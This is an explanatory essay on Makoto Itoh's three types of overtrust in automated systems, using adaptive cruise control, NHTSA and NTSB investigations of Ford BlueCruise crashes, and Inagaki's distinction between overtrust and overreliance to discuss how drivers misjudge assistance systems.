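# Overtrust in automated systems: Itoh's three types and their safety consequences

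## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People overtrust an automated system when they expect more of it than it can deliver. This can happen wherever a person supervises a machine that has taken over a task, as in cockpits, on ships' bridges, in factory control rooms and, more recently, in ordinary cars. Makoto Itoh, who studies human factors (how people and machines work together) at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, distinguished three types of overtrust in his work on driver assistance. A user may think the system fails less often than it does, may expect it to handle situations it wasn't designed for, or may misunderstand what job it does.

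A driver has used adaptive cruise control (ACC) on the motorway for a year. Her car slowed down whenever the traffic ahead did, and she has gradually stopped keeping her foot over the brake. Today the van in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary queue. She waits for her car to brake, but many cars with ACC will not brake in this situation, even when the system is working properly.

### How adaptive cruise control works

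On an empty road, ACC holds the speed the driver has set. When a sensor at the front of the car finds a slower vehicle in the lane, ACC eases off or brakes until the car follows at a safe time gap, and it speeds up again once the lane clears.

Itoh, in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, attributed ACC's trouble with stopped vehicles to the sensor. The older systems he studied find vehicles with a laser radar, which detects reflectors but cannot distinguish those on a guardrail from those on the back of a car. Their approach speeds usually differ. To a car travelling at 100 km/h, a guardrail post approaches at 100 km/h, while a lorry travelling at 80 km/h approaches at only 20 km/h. The designers therefore made ACC discard any reflector that stands still or approaches very fast. This rule stops the car from repeatedly braking for guardrails, but it also makes ACC discard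 the tail of a traffic jam, because a stopped car approaches at the same speed as a guardrail post. The cut-off varies by model, and carmakers sometimes keep it confidential. One system on sale in Japan ignored anything moving slower than 20 km/h.

Car manuals explain when adaptive cruise control (ACC) will not brake. Volvo Cars, in *Radar sensor*, warned that ACC does not brake for slow or stationary vehicles. Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* describes a later version, in which a car following another at under about 30 km/h will brake if its target changes from a moving vehicle to a stationary one. Above that speed, it ignores the stationary vehicle and accelerates to the driver's stored speed. Polestar gives the same threshold in *Change of target with cruise control functions*.

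Better sensors have not removed the trade-off. Ford's recent cars combine cameras with radar, and their ACC can detect stationary vehicles. But *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, records that Ford designed ACC not to respond to stationary objects when the car approaches them at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, because the sensors may falsely detect obstacles at long distances. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, adds steering to ACC. NHTSA opened its investigation after two fatal collisions at night in which cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph and neither the driver nor the system braked. It also collected 2,004 non-crash reports from Ford owners and other sources, and found a pattern of complaints that ACC had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle. The drivers often described the lack of braking as unexpected.

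The NTSB (2026), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both fatal crashes. But mistaken belief about the system does not clearly explain either crash, because a navigation screen had probably distracted one driver, and the other was intoxicated and using a phone (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). NHTSA has since begun investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, over the same type of collision, with five crashes into stopped vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

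Experiments are a better guide to what drivers believe than evidence from crashes. Itoh cites a 1995 simulator study by Nilsson in which some drivers failed to step in as they approached a stopped queue, because they believed ACC could handle it. Itoh also cites 2011 research by Larsson, which found that people who used ACC on real roads did not adequately understand its limits either.

### Four terms

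Skores reported that Ford, in its reply to the NTSB, said the investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. But a system can work as its designers intended and still not do what the driver is counting on it to do. It therefore helps to have separate terms for what the machine is like, what the person thinks of it, and what the person does.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, namely how likely it is to do its job in the situations it was designed for. Itoh counts only those situations. If ACC can brake only gently, an emergency that calls for hard braking is outside its scope and does not count against its trustworthiness. By the same reasoning, the stopped queue does not count against it either.

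Trust is a property of the person. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later researchers have relied on heavily, Lee and See define it as an attitude: the person expects an agent, human or machine, to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The last condition matters because someone who does not depend on a system has no need to trust it. Itoh's notion is narrower and closer to a belief. It is the person's estimate of how likely the system is to do what they expect. Lee and See would treat beliefs as what the attitude forms from. The difference matters little here, since on either account the person can be wrong about the machine.

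Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the braking to ACC. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a tired driver may well use a system she has doubts about.

Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness, and trust can be too high or too low. The cruise ship Royal Majesty is a standard example of excessive trust. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe how the ship lost its satellite signal and the navigation system switched to estimating its position from speed and heading. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on course. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, despite lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water, until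 the ship ran aground.

Operators can also trust automation too little. When paper mills brought in automated controllers, some operators rejected them, and the mills lost part of the benefit. Many of the operators had judged the process by its sounds, smells and vibrations, which they could no longer do from a control room. A driver with well-calibrated trust lets adaptive cruise control (ACC) follow moving traffic but brakes for a standing queue herself. Itoh points out that even complete trust is appropriate if a system really is perfectly trustworthy.

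Trust is hard to keep calibrated because it has inertia. According to Lee and Seppelt, it rises and falls gradually, and it can stay low long after a system has recovered from a spell of failures. Trust also sometimes responds to things with no apparent bearing on what a system can do, including the colours and layout of the screen.

### Where the ideas came from

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, suggested in the 1970s that trust might affect how people deal with automation much as it affects how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir developed the idea in work published from 1987 onward, drawing on psychological research on close relationships. In those relationships, trust seems to start with predictability (the partner behaves as expected), then move to dependability (the partner can be counted on), and finally to faith that the partner will stay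 dependable in situations the couple has not yet faced. Muir proposed that trust in machines grows through similar stages.

Her later experiments gave more support to the importance of trust than to the stages. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators used automation they trusted and went back to manual control when they distrusted it. The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, which is sensible when the trust is deserved. But the stages appeared in reverse order, with faith important early on and predictability last. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read a description of what the automation was for, which gave them grounds for faith before they had any experience with it. In their view, predictability, dependability and faith are different grounds for trust, and a person can start from any of them.

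Lee and Moray, meanwhile, had followed how operators' trust changed as a system developed faults. They suggested in 1992 that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on two things, trust in the machine and confidence in one's own ability to do the job by hand. An operator with little faith in either has no comfortable option. The same paper divided trust into four dimensions, which a lift can illustrate:

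- Foundation is the assumption that the laws of nature and the social order hold. A passenger takes it for granted that steel cables will be as strong tomorrow as they are today.
- Performance is the expectation of consistent, stable and desirable behaviour. The lift has come every time this year and has stopped at the right floor.
- Process is an understanding of the methods or rules that govern the behaviour. The passenger knows that a safety brake grips the rails if the lift starts to fall.
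- Purpose is an understanding of the designers' motives or intentions. The builders put the lift in for everyday trips between floors, and the sign telling people to take the stairs in a fire marks where that intention ends.

A person can overrate a system on any of these. In *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving* (2016), Toshiyuki Inagaki, a colleague of Itoh's at Tsukuba, gave a driving example for each. For foundation, a driver assumes that ACC obeys traffic rules, follows the car ahead into a junction and gets stuck there in a jam. For performance, a driver has a steering system that has always followed the lane markings, but it loses them at a junction and the car enters the oncoming lane. For process, a driver has never learned how such a system steers and sees no need to, until a car cuts in, the system loses the markings and the steering becomes unstable. For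 purpose, a driver notices that ACC is not slowing for a car that is cutting in, and assumes that there must be a reason.

Later papers drop foundation from the list of four. Lee and See credit Lee and Moray with only performance, process and purpose. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011), Inagaki set foundation aside, arguing that driver assistance usually satisfies it, though this is slightly at odds with his own later example of the blocked junction. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (Cui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which Itoh co-wrote, links Muir's terms to the remaining three, matching predictability to performance, dependability to process and faith to purpose.

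Purpose is the hardest of these dimensions to carry over from people to machines. Between people it means goodwill, which a cruise control doesn't have. Lee and See answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so trust based on purpose is well founded only if someone has told the user what those intentions were. They also observe that people use what they know about one dimension to infer what they don't know about another. The driver in the opening example had spent a year watching ACC slow the car, which is evidence about performance. She may have inferred from this that ACC's purpose is to stop her from hitting the vehicle in front.

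In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley shifted the focus from attitudes to behaviour and introduced two terms that the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the rejection of automation that could have helped. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues summarised earlier research as showing that operators often do both. Lee and See linked these terms to calibration, with overtrust leading to misuse and distrust leading to disuse.

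### What calibration leaves out

Lee and See drew calibration as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust) and falls short of it below (distrust).

Suppose three drivers have the same ACC. One thinks it never malfunctions, another thinks it can brake as hard as he can, and the third thinks it stops for standing traffic. All three belong above the diagonal, perhaps at the same height, so the graph may not distinguish them. Yet the first driver's problem calls for a more reliable machine, while the second driver needs to know the limit of its braking. The third misunderstands what the system is for, and neither remedy would correct that. Itoh's practical objection was that knowing only that trust exceeds trustworthiness is little help to a designer.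 He thought researchers had neglected the question partly because many of them were more interested in getting people to accept automation.

Under Itoh's strict definition of trustworthiness, comparing a driver's overall trust with a system's overall trustworthiness can even miss overtrust. Suppose that the ACC in the opening example works flawlessly in every situation it was designed for, and that the driver trusts it completely. Trust and trustworthiness are then both complete, so the comparison shows no overtrust, even though she is heading for the back of a stationary car, which the ACC was not designed to handle.

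Itoh is too harsh in saying that Lee and See discussed calibration without taking the several dimensions of trust into account. Their review discusses performance, process and purpose at length as grounds for trust. It also uses the term "functional specificity" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions and modes. A driver whose trust has enough functional specificity would trust ACC to follow a moving car but not to stop for a parked one. But Lee and See define overtrust only as trust that exceeds what the system can do, without using these distinctions to specify in what respect.

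## Itoh's definition of overtrust

Itoh published his full definition of overtrust in 2012, in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, after working towards it for about ten years. The earlier versions help to explain the final one, because each could describe only some kinds of overtrust.

### From a range to a probability

Some of Itoh's early work on trust dealt with malfunctions. In *Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions*, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2000) started from the finding that malfunctions lower operators' trust and that trust depends on a system's reliability. They ran two experiments to learn whether the pattern of malfunctions also matters. Research of this kind can show that a person misjudges how often a machine fails, but it is less useful for identifying someone who misjudges only which situations the machine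 can handle.

In 2002 and 2003 Itoh ran a publicly funded project on how people come to overtrust automation. In its official record, *情報と経験に基づく過信への過程とその多様性の認知工学的解析* (roughly, "a cognitive-engineering analysis of the routes to overtrust and their variety"), he noted that researchers used "overtrust" in many senses. He distinguished these senses by examining aviation accidents and disasters in which overtrust had played a part. He also confirmed that trained people can overtrust automation. He found that professionals keep their overtrust from surfacing by checking one another. Because drivers are such a mixed group, however, he thought their protection would have to come from engineering.

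Itoh then concentrated on overtrust that comes from a faulty mental model, meaning the user's understanding of the system. Some users overestimate the limits of a system's abilities, and others misunderstand what it does. These errors are recognisable as early forms of his second and third types.

Itoh, Inahashi and Tanaka (2003) model overtrust as an overestimate of a system's ability. Their paper, *自動化システムの限界とその根拠の情報不足による過信*, examines overtrust that arises when users know too little about a system's limits. In the model, trust is the range within which a person expects the system to succeed. The system is guaranteed to work up to its designed limit and may still work beyond that, up to its actual limit. A person overtrusts the system when they expect it to succeed beyond its actual limit.

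For example, a bridge may be signed for 10 tonnes but able to carry 15. A driver who expects it to hold his 12-tonne lorry is relying on it beyond its designed limit but within its actual one, so under the 2003 model he doesn't overtrust it. He would overtrust it if he expected it to hold 16 tonnes.

The experiment in the same paper varied what people knew about the two limits. One group learned only the designed limit, another learned both limits, and a third learned both limits and the reasons for them. Among people who knew only the designed limit, the expected range sometimes widened with experience, apparently because they were trying to find out where the system would actually stop working. Those who knew both limits tended to extend their expectations to the actual limit from the start, as if the margin were available for use. Those who also knew the reasons tended to keep their expectations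 short of the actual limit, and these expectations grew little.

The 2003 model treats everything within a range alike. Suppose a user knows exactly where a system's limits lie but thinks it fails once in a thousand times, when it really fails once in ten. Her range is correct, so her trust counts as correct under the model.

In *Necessity of Supporting Situation Awareness for Preventing Overtrust in Automation*, Itoh (2008) examined how users come to expect more of a system than it can do. He used a microworld, a simplified computer simulation, and observed excessive trust in three of 33 participants. It arose when a participant meant to take manual control but pressed the automation button by mistake, and the operation happened to succeed. Three cases are very few, and the cause is unusual, but they illustrate Itoh's point, repeated in 2012, that even a vigilant person may trust a system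 too much if they misunderstand what it can do.

By 2011 Itoh was treating overtrust as a group of related errors. In *A model of trust in automation* (Itoh, 2011), a four-page paper for a conference in Tokyo that September, he wrote that the notion was still confused and proposed a model for discussing its types and their causes. Three weeks later, in an invited talk to Japanese electronics engineers titled *Is it possible to avoid user overtrust in technologies by technologies?*, he argued from the model that several types of overtrust exist. In the 2012 article he wrote that there are at least three, and he supplied the mathematics.

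### The formula for trustworthiness

Itoh's trustworthiness is an average success rate over the situations a system was designed for, weighted by how often each one comes up. The formula needs five ingredients:

- S is the situation the system currently faces.
- S_d is the set of designed conditions, made up of the situations s₁, s₂ and so on. No two of them overlap, and together they cover everything the designers planned for.
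- P_d(S = sᵢ) is the probability that situation sᵢ occurs. The letter d marks it as a figure that comes from the design. Over all the situations in S_d, these probabilities add up to 1.
- F_a is the system's function, the job it has to do.
- A is the event that the system does that job successfully. P_d(A | S = sᵢ) is the probability of success given that the situation is sᵢ.

The trustworthiness of the system, T_d, is then:

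T_d = Σᵢ P_d(A | S = sᵢ) × P_d(S = sᵢ)

Σ stands for a sum over the designed situations. Each term is the chance of success in a situation multiplied by the chance that the situation occurs.

Itoh's example is an ACC that can brake at up to 0.25 G, which slows a car by nearly 9 km/h every second. He groups situations by how hard the car has to brake, and assumes that the system fails one time in ten in the group that needs the hardest braking and never fails in the others.

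| Situation | Braking needed | How often it occurs | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | up to 0.05 G | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| s₂ | 0.05 to 0.15 G | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| s₃ | 0.15 to 0.25 G | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The total is 1×0.5 + 1×0.3 + 0.9×0.2 = 0.98. The ACC can be expected to fail on two of every hundred occasions for braking, both among the twenty that call for the hardest braking.

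The table omits situations that need more than 0.25 G because the system wasn't designed for them. In Itoh's view, a properly designed and manufactured system should score exactly 1, and a lower score reflects unforeseen factors or events.

The total also depends on how often the designers expect each situation to occur. If hard braking made up half of all occasions, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the total for the same ACC with the same faults would be only 0.95. The figure for a driver on a crowded motorway may well differ from the one in the design documents.

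### The formula for trust

Trust has the same structure, with the user's beliefs in place of the facts. S_h is the set of situations in which the user thinks the system may work well, and S′ is the current situation as the user sees it. P_h(S′ = s′ᵢ) is the user's own estimate of how often each situation arises. F_h is the job the user expects the system to do. Itoh puts the event of success in quotation marks, "A", because it means success at the job the user has in mind, which may differ from the system's real one. The user's overall trust, T_h, is:

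T_h = Σᵢ P_h("A" | S′ = s′ᵢ) × P_h(S′ = s′ᵢ)

Itoh then imagines a driver with the same ACC who thinks it can brake at up to about 0.2 G. This driver sees only two kinds of situation: those where 0.1 G is enough, and those that need between 0.1 and 0.2 G. These are assumed to make up 60% and 40% of cases. The ACC has braked at up to 0.2 G for him and has never failed, so he gives it a probability of success of 1 in both. His overall trust is 1×0.6 + 1×0.4 = 1.0.

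*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a similar model, in which trust is a probability distribution over whether a system's actions are correct, given the system and the situation. In that model, people make mistakes when they don't understand the conditions that lead to good or bad performance. Itoh's formulas also distinguish the user's list of situations from the designers' list, and the job the user expects from the job the system does, and his definition of overtrust depends on both distinctions.

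### Three conditions

One could define overtrust as T_h being greater than T_d. Itoh considered this and rejected it. He counts a person's trust as excessive if it meets at least one of the following conditions:

- Condition (i): P_h("A" | S′ = s) > P_d(A | S = s) for some situation s in S_d. In a situation that the system was designed for, the user thinks success more likely than it is. This is the first type, overtrust in reliability.
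- Condition (ii): S_h \ S_d ≠ ∅. The left-hand side stands for the situations that are in the user's set but not in the designed set, and ∅ is the empty set. The user expects the system to work in at least one situation outside its designed conditions. This is the second type, overtrust in range.
- Condition (iii): F_h is not equivalent to F_a. The user expects the system to do a job that it wasn't designed to do. This is the third type, overtrust from misunderstanding.

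A driver who believes that this ACC never fails, even when it must brake at 0.25 G, meets condition (i), because its true success rate for hard braking is 0.9. Itoh seems almost reluctant to include such cases. He argues that a system should, in principle, always succeed in its designed conditions, so no one could overestimate it there. He accepts that real systems fall short, and he links this type to reduced vigilance against malfunctions, but he thinks the main remedy is to make the system more reliable.

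His example of condition (ii) is a driver who expects ACC to prevent a rear-end crash that only harder braking than the ACC applies could prevent. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h must brake at a steady 0.3 G to stop in the distance available. If the ACC brakes at 0.25 G, the car will still be moving at about 41 km/h when it reaches the point where it should have stopped, although nothing has malfunctioned.

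Itoh's example for condition (iii) is the driver from the previous section, who waits for ACC to brake for the stopped cars at the end of a traffic jam. He cites a 2009 study by Dickie and Boyle, who found that many drivers were unfamiliar with this limitation.

Experimenters have since begun to vary whether a system malfunctions or reaches its limit. *Impacts of System Transparency and System Failure on Driver Trust* (Lee, Abe and colleagues, 2020), a simulator study that Itoh co-wrote, collected drivers' trust ratings under both kinds of failure.

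Two of the conditions need a charitable reading. Taken literally, condition (ii) would class the careful driver in Itoh's own example as overtrusting. The driver's categories (up to 0.1 G, and 0.1 to 0.2 G) differ from the designers', so his set contains elements that aren't in S_d. Itoh clearly doesn't mean this. The sets have to stand for the range of road situations they cover, and the driver's range, up to 0.2 G, falls within the designers' range, up to 0.25 G.

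Condition (iii) has a similar gap. As written in symbols, it requires only that the function the user expects not be equivalent to the real one. A driver who thinks that ACC only holds a set speed, and doesn't know that it also slows for traffic, meets this condition. But she expects too little of ACC, which is hardly overtrust. Itoh's explanation closes the gap by describing a user who expects work that the automation was not designed to provide.

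*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) avoids these difficulties with a later, coarser definition, under which a driver overtrusts a system if the driver trusts it and it cannot respond to the driving task. This is easier to apply because it requires only two yes-or-no answers. But it is unclear how the definition applies to an ACC that can respond and does so nine times out of ten. A driver who thinks that ACC is infallible is making a mistake of degree, which Itoh's probabilities are meant to capture.

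### Why comparing totals fails

In Itoh's example, a careful driver has a trust of 1.0 in an ACC system with a trustworthiness of 0.98. Itoh says the driver clearly does not overtrust the system, although comparing the two totals would imply that he does. The reason seems to be that the driver never relies on the ACC for the hardest braking, where it sometimes fails.

That is true only if the failures occur above 0.2 G. Itoh says only that they occur between 0.15 and 0.25 G, and the driver relies on the lower part of that band. If half of the situations in the band need less than 0.2 G and half need more, at least two different distributions of the failures would give an average of 0.9 for the band.

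| Braking needed | How often it occurs | True success rate if all failures are above 0.2 G | True success rate if failures are spread evenly | What the careful driver believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.15 G | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 G | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 G | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | does not expect it to work |
| Overall | | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

If all the failures are above 0.2 G, the driver is right whenever he trusts the ACC. If they are spread evenly, he is certain the ACC will succeed in situations where it fails one time in ten, so he meets condition (i) and Itoh's verdict on him is wrong. The totals are 0.98 and 1.0 in both cases, so comparing them does not show whether a driver overtrusts.

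The driver's clean record with the ACC doesn't show that his trust is justified either. If the true success rate between 0.15 and 0.2 G is 0.9, a driver has about a 35% chance of getting through ten such episodes without a failure.

Overtrust can also occur when a driver's overall trust is lower than the system's overall reliability. A more sceptical driver might think that the ACC works nine times out of ten in every situation, including gentle braking, firm braking and emergencies that need more than 0.25 G. Her overall trust is then 0.9, however often she thinks each situation occurs. The ACC's overall reliability is 0.98, so she appears to trust it too little.

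The driver trusts the system too little in gentle braking, where it never fails and she expects it to fail one time in ten. But she expects it to succeed in nine out of ten emergencies that exceed its braking power, which meets condition (ii). On Itoh's figures, she doesn't meet condition (i), because her expected success rate of 0.9 is no higher than the true rate in any of his three designed situations. A designer who looked only at the totals would conclude that she needed encouragement to trust the system more. If that encouragement raised her trust in every situation, she would become even more confident about the emergencies.

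Comparing T_h with T_d is meaningless when the driver misunderstands the system's function. T_d is the probability that the ACC will do its real job, such as keeping a safe gap behind moving traffic. If a driver thinks its job is to stop the car before it hits anything, T_h is the probability of a different event, even if the two numbers are equal.

### Performance and purpose

Itoh ties two of his conditions to the dimensions of trust that Lee and Moray had proposed twenty years earlier. He relates condition (ii), on range, to performance (the expectation that a system will behave in a consistent and desirable way) and condition (iii), on function, to purpose (the designers' intentions for the system). In his conclusions, he calls the two types overtrust in terms of performance and overtrust in terms of purpose.

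The link between function and purpose is fairly natural, because anyone who misunderstands a system's function also misunderstands what its designers built it for. The link between range and performance is less direct. Itoh supposes that people who see a system do well in familiar situations extend their good opinion of it to situations they have never seen it in, which he calls the ripple effect. Inagaki describes overrated performance in much the same way, with a driver who reasons that because the system has coped with everything so far, it will cope with whatever comes next.

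But performance fits condition (i) at least as well. A user who underestimates how often a system malfunctions has overrated its consistency, which is close to Lee and Moray's wording. Itoh doesn't assign condition (i) to any dimension, and he gives process, the user's understanding of how a system works, no condition of its own. A driver can be wrong about how ACC detects vehicles and still be right about its job, its range and its failure rate, in which case none of the conditions applies to her. Her mistake becomes overtrust only when it leads her to expect too much in one of those three respects. The dimensions are therefore better read as people's grounds for trust, and the conditions as ways their expectations can be excessive, so the two lists needn't match one to one.

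### Doubts about the mathematics

Itoh raised two doubts about his own model. Nobody had tested whether people's overall trust follows the formula for T_h, and people may not be able to give probabilities that obey the rules of probability.

The formula for T_h implies that a person's overall trust is a weighted average. If a driver gives ACC a 95% chance of success in gentle braking and an 80% chance in firm braking, and expects no other situations, her overall trust must lie between those figures. But she might report 97%. She might also give one frightening failure more weight than its frequency warrants, or keep trusting the system less for weeks after its faults have been repaired, as Lee and Seppelt's work on the inertia of trust suggests. An experimenter could test the formula by asking drivers for the separate estimates and an overall one, then comparing the overall estimate with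 the calculated average. Itoh used the model in 2012 only to work out what kinds of overtrust are possible, and left such tests to later studies.

Itoh's definition of overtrust would still hold if the formula were wrong, because none of its three conditions contains T_h or T_d. Itoh uses these totals mainly to show why totals are a poor guide. Condition (iii) involves no probabilities, and condition (ii) requires only a list of the situations in which the user expects the system to work. Condition (i) is more open to challenge because it requires a number for the user's belief about a particular situation, but it doesn't require the user's numbers to be consistent with one another.

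Itoh suggested the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, for people whose beliefs don't behave like probabilities. Ordinary probability divides all of a person's confidence between success and failure. A driver who has never used ACC and one who has seen it fail half the time might both put the chance of success at 50%, although the newcomer doesn't know how likely it is. Dempster–Shafer theory lets a person leave some confidence uncommitted. The newcomer could leave all of it uncommitted, while the experienced driver commits half to success and half to failure.

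This suits trust well, since people often have little evidence when they decide whether to rely on a system. But Itoh would have to rewrite condition (i). Suppose a driver commits 0.5 of her confidence to success and 0.1 to failure, and leaves 0.4 open. In the theory's terms, her belief in success is 0.5, and its plausibility, which includes everything she hasn't committed to failure, is 0.9. If the system really succeeds 70% of the time, she overtrusts it judged by plausibility but not by belief. Itoh didn't say which he would compare with the true rate. Belief seems the better choice if overtrust is about what a person positively expects. Plausibility would be the more cautious standard for a designer, because it also counts people who could easily talk themselves into relying on the system.

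The formulas also describe a driver's trust at a single moment without explaining how it developed, and Itoh wrote that he would take up the dynamics in a different paper. Wen and Mounir (2025), in *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety*, offer one way to add them. They represent trust as a probability distribution over the system's possible success rates, which shifts with each success or failure and also allows for forgetting. This distribution can distinguish the newcomer from the experienced driver without leaving probability theory, because the newcomer's is broad and the experienced driver's is narrow. In simulated driving scenarios, the model reproduced the growth of overtrust after repeated good outcomes, but data from real drivers are needed to show whether their trust changes in the same way. Unless the model keeps a separate record for each kind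 of situation, it will also combine easy successes with hard ones and have the same problem as the totals.

The boundary between conditions (ii) and (iii) also depends on how one words the system's function, which Itoh didn't discuss. If the function of ACC is to slow the car for vehicles ahead, then a stationary queue is outside its designed conditions, and a driver who expects it to brake has overestimated its range. If its function is to follow moving vehicles, she has misunderstood its job. Itoh chose the second description. She overtrusts the system under either description, but a designer might respond to the first by showing her where the system's limits are, and to the second by explaining what it is for.

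## How overtrust differs from overreliance and other errors

Itoh's three conditions concern what a person expects of a system, not what the person then does. A driver who wrongly expects adaptive cruise control (ACC) to stop for a traffic queue may still brake out of habit. Toshiyuki Inagaki, Itoh's colleague at Tsukuba, treated the expectation and the action as separate errors, and in 2013 he and Itoh published a framework based on this distinction.

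### Judgement and action

Inagaki treats overtrust as a wrong diagnosis, in which the driver concludes that a system is trustworthy when it isn't, and overreliance as a wrong choice of action, in which the driver relies on the system because of that diagnosis. Suppose a roadside transmitter warns drivers about cars hidden behind the buildings at a crossing. It nearly always works, so a driver who hears no warning can be fairly confident that the road is clear. If she assumes that it never misses a car, she overtrusts it, and if she therefore pulls out without looking, she also overrelies on it.

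Reliance is wrong only when it rests on overtrust. Inagaki (2010), in *Safety and Peace of Mind in Human-Machine Collaborations*, objected to the common warning that people must not come to rely on a system. He argued that relying on something that deserves trust is reasonable and lightens a person's workload.

Under Inagaki's definition, a person who relies on a system while knowing that it can't cope does not overrely on it. The NTSB would have had to show that the drivers in the fatal BlueCruise crashes had misjudged the system before citing overreliance in this sense. Most writers use "overreliance" more loosely, to mean relying on a system when one shouldn't. The loose sense is easier to apply because investigators can often establish that a driver didn't brake even if they don't know what the driver believed.

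Inagaki and Itoh's 2013 framework has three axes for each error. For overtrust, they are:

- the dimension of trust that the driver overrates
- the target object, meaning what the driver places the trust in
- the chances the driver gets to observe the system at work.

For overreliance, they are:

- the type of action the driver selects
- the benefits the driver expects from relying on the system
- the time the driver has to intervene if it disappoints.

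### Inagaki's types and Itoh's conditions

The first axis classifies overtrust by Lee and Moray's four dimensions of trust, which produces a competing classification to Itoh's. Inagaki set aside one of these dimensions, foundation, in 2011, but in a 2018 Japanese text he counted four types of overtrust, one for each dimension, and illustrated some of them with new cases.

Itoh's example of overtrust in a system's performance is an older ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. It calculates the danger from the aircraft's height above the ground and how fast that height is changing. A cliff ahead hardly affects either figure until the aircraft has almost reached it, so the warning comes very late. A pilot who expects the system to warn of any mountain in good time overrates its performance. Pilots also distrusted this system because it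 often gave false alarms.

To illustrate overtrust in a system's process, Inagaki describes a lane-keeping system that switches itself off when it detects no steering by the driver for a while. A driver who doesn't know this rests one hand lightly on the wheel to see how well the system works. The car holds its lane on a straight road but goes straight on at the next gentle bend. Inagaki argues that the driver's mistake was not knowing the rule for when the system operates, rather than overrating its ability, because the system can take bends like this one.

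Itoh's example of overtrust in a system's purpose comes from highly automated airliners. A pilot who flies 800 to 900 hours a year may fly by hand for only about three of those hours. When the aircraft does something puzzling, the pilot may suppose that the computer must have a good reason.

The table lists these cases alongside some of Itoh's. Neither man classified the other's examples, so some entries are a matter of judgement.

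| Case | Inagaki's type | Itoh's condition |
|---|---|---|
| A user thinks malfunctions are rarer than they are | Performance | (i), reliability |
| A pilot expects an early warning of a cliff | Performance | (ii), range |
| A driver expects ACC to stop for a queue because it has always braked before | Performance | (iii), function |
| A driver doesn't know that lane keeping switches itself off | Process | (ii), if driving with a light hand is outside the designed conditions |
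| A pilot assumes that the computer has a good reason | Purpose | None, until the pilot expects something specific |
| A driver expects an automated car to obey traffic rules at a junction | Foundation | (iii), function |

Itoh and Inagaki disagree most over purpose. For Itoh, the mistake is about what a system is for. Inagaki's pilot may know what an autopilot is for, but wrongly assumes it has reasons that nobody can see. One driver may expect ACC to stop for a queue because it has always braked before, and another because a salesman told her that it prevents collisions. Itoh would group them together, but Inagaki might not, because their grounds for trust differ. Itoh's conditions are more useful for working out what could go wrong on the road, but a designer who wants to change a driver's belief also needs to know where it came from.

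### Everyday and emergency systems

Inagaki used the other axes to compare ACC with automatic emergency braking. When a car approaches the vehicle ahead too fast, the emergency braking system tightens the seat belt and sounds a warning, then brakes by itself if the driver is late to respond.

A driver sees adaptive cruise control (ACC) at work every day and easily forms a picture of how it behaves. If she likes what she sees, she comes to trust it. She then leaves it to handle a situation that looks familiar but differs in an important way. Relying on ACC also lets her stretch her legs or concentrate on finding the route, and she usually has time to take over if it does something unexpected. Inagaki concluded that both overtrust and overreliance are real possibilities with ACC.

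Emergency braking differs on all these points. Most drivers rarely see it operate and may have only a dealer's assurance that it works. It acts for a few seconds, which is too short for the driver to do anything useful with the time saved or to notice and correct inadequate braking. Inagaki accepted that people sometimes overtrust things without concrete evidence, so a driver might still overtrust emergency braking. But he did not think such a driver would turn to another task and trust the brakes with her life.

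Japanese regulators had feared that drivers would stop paying attention if their cars could prevent collisions by themselves. Carmakers in Japan therefore designed emergency braking to make a crash less severe, not to avoid it. This meant that the braking was not designed to prevent a crash when the driver failed to react. Japanese investigators examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. A task force of the Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which brings together Japan's government, carmakers and universities, accepted Inagaki's argument and decided in 2011 that emergency braking should aim to avoid collisions. The system would brake at the last moment that could still prevent the crash, so that it would not interfere with the driver.

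### Relying on brakes that rarely act

Inagaki is right that overtrust in emergency braking need not lead to overreliance, but his argument that it seldom does is weaker. He considered only the few seconds in which the brakes act, and a driver can rely on them long before then. She can follow the car in front more closely, or look at her phone for longer, because she counts on the brakes to protect her if something goes wrong. The benefits add up over the whole journey, and she never faces a moment when she must choose between looking at her phone and avoiding a crash.

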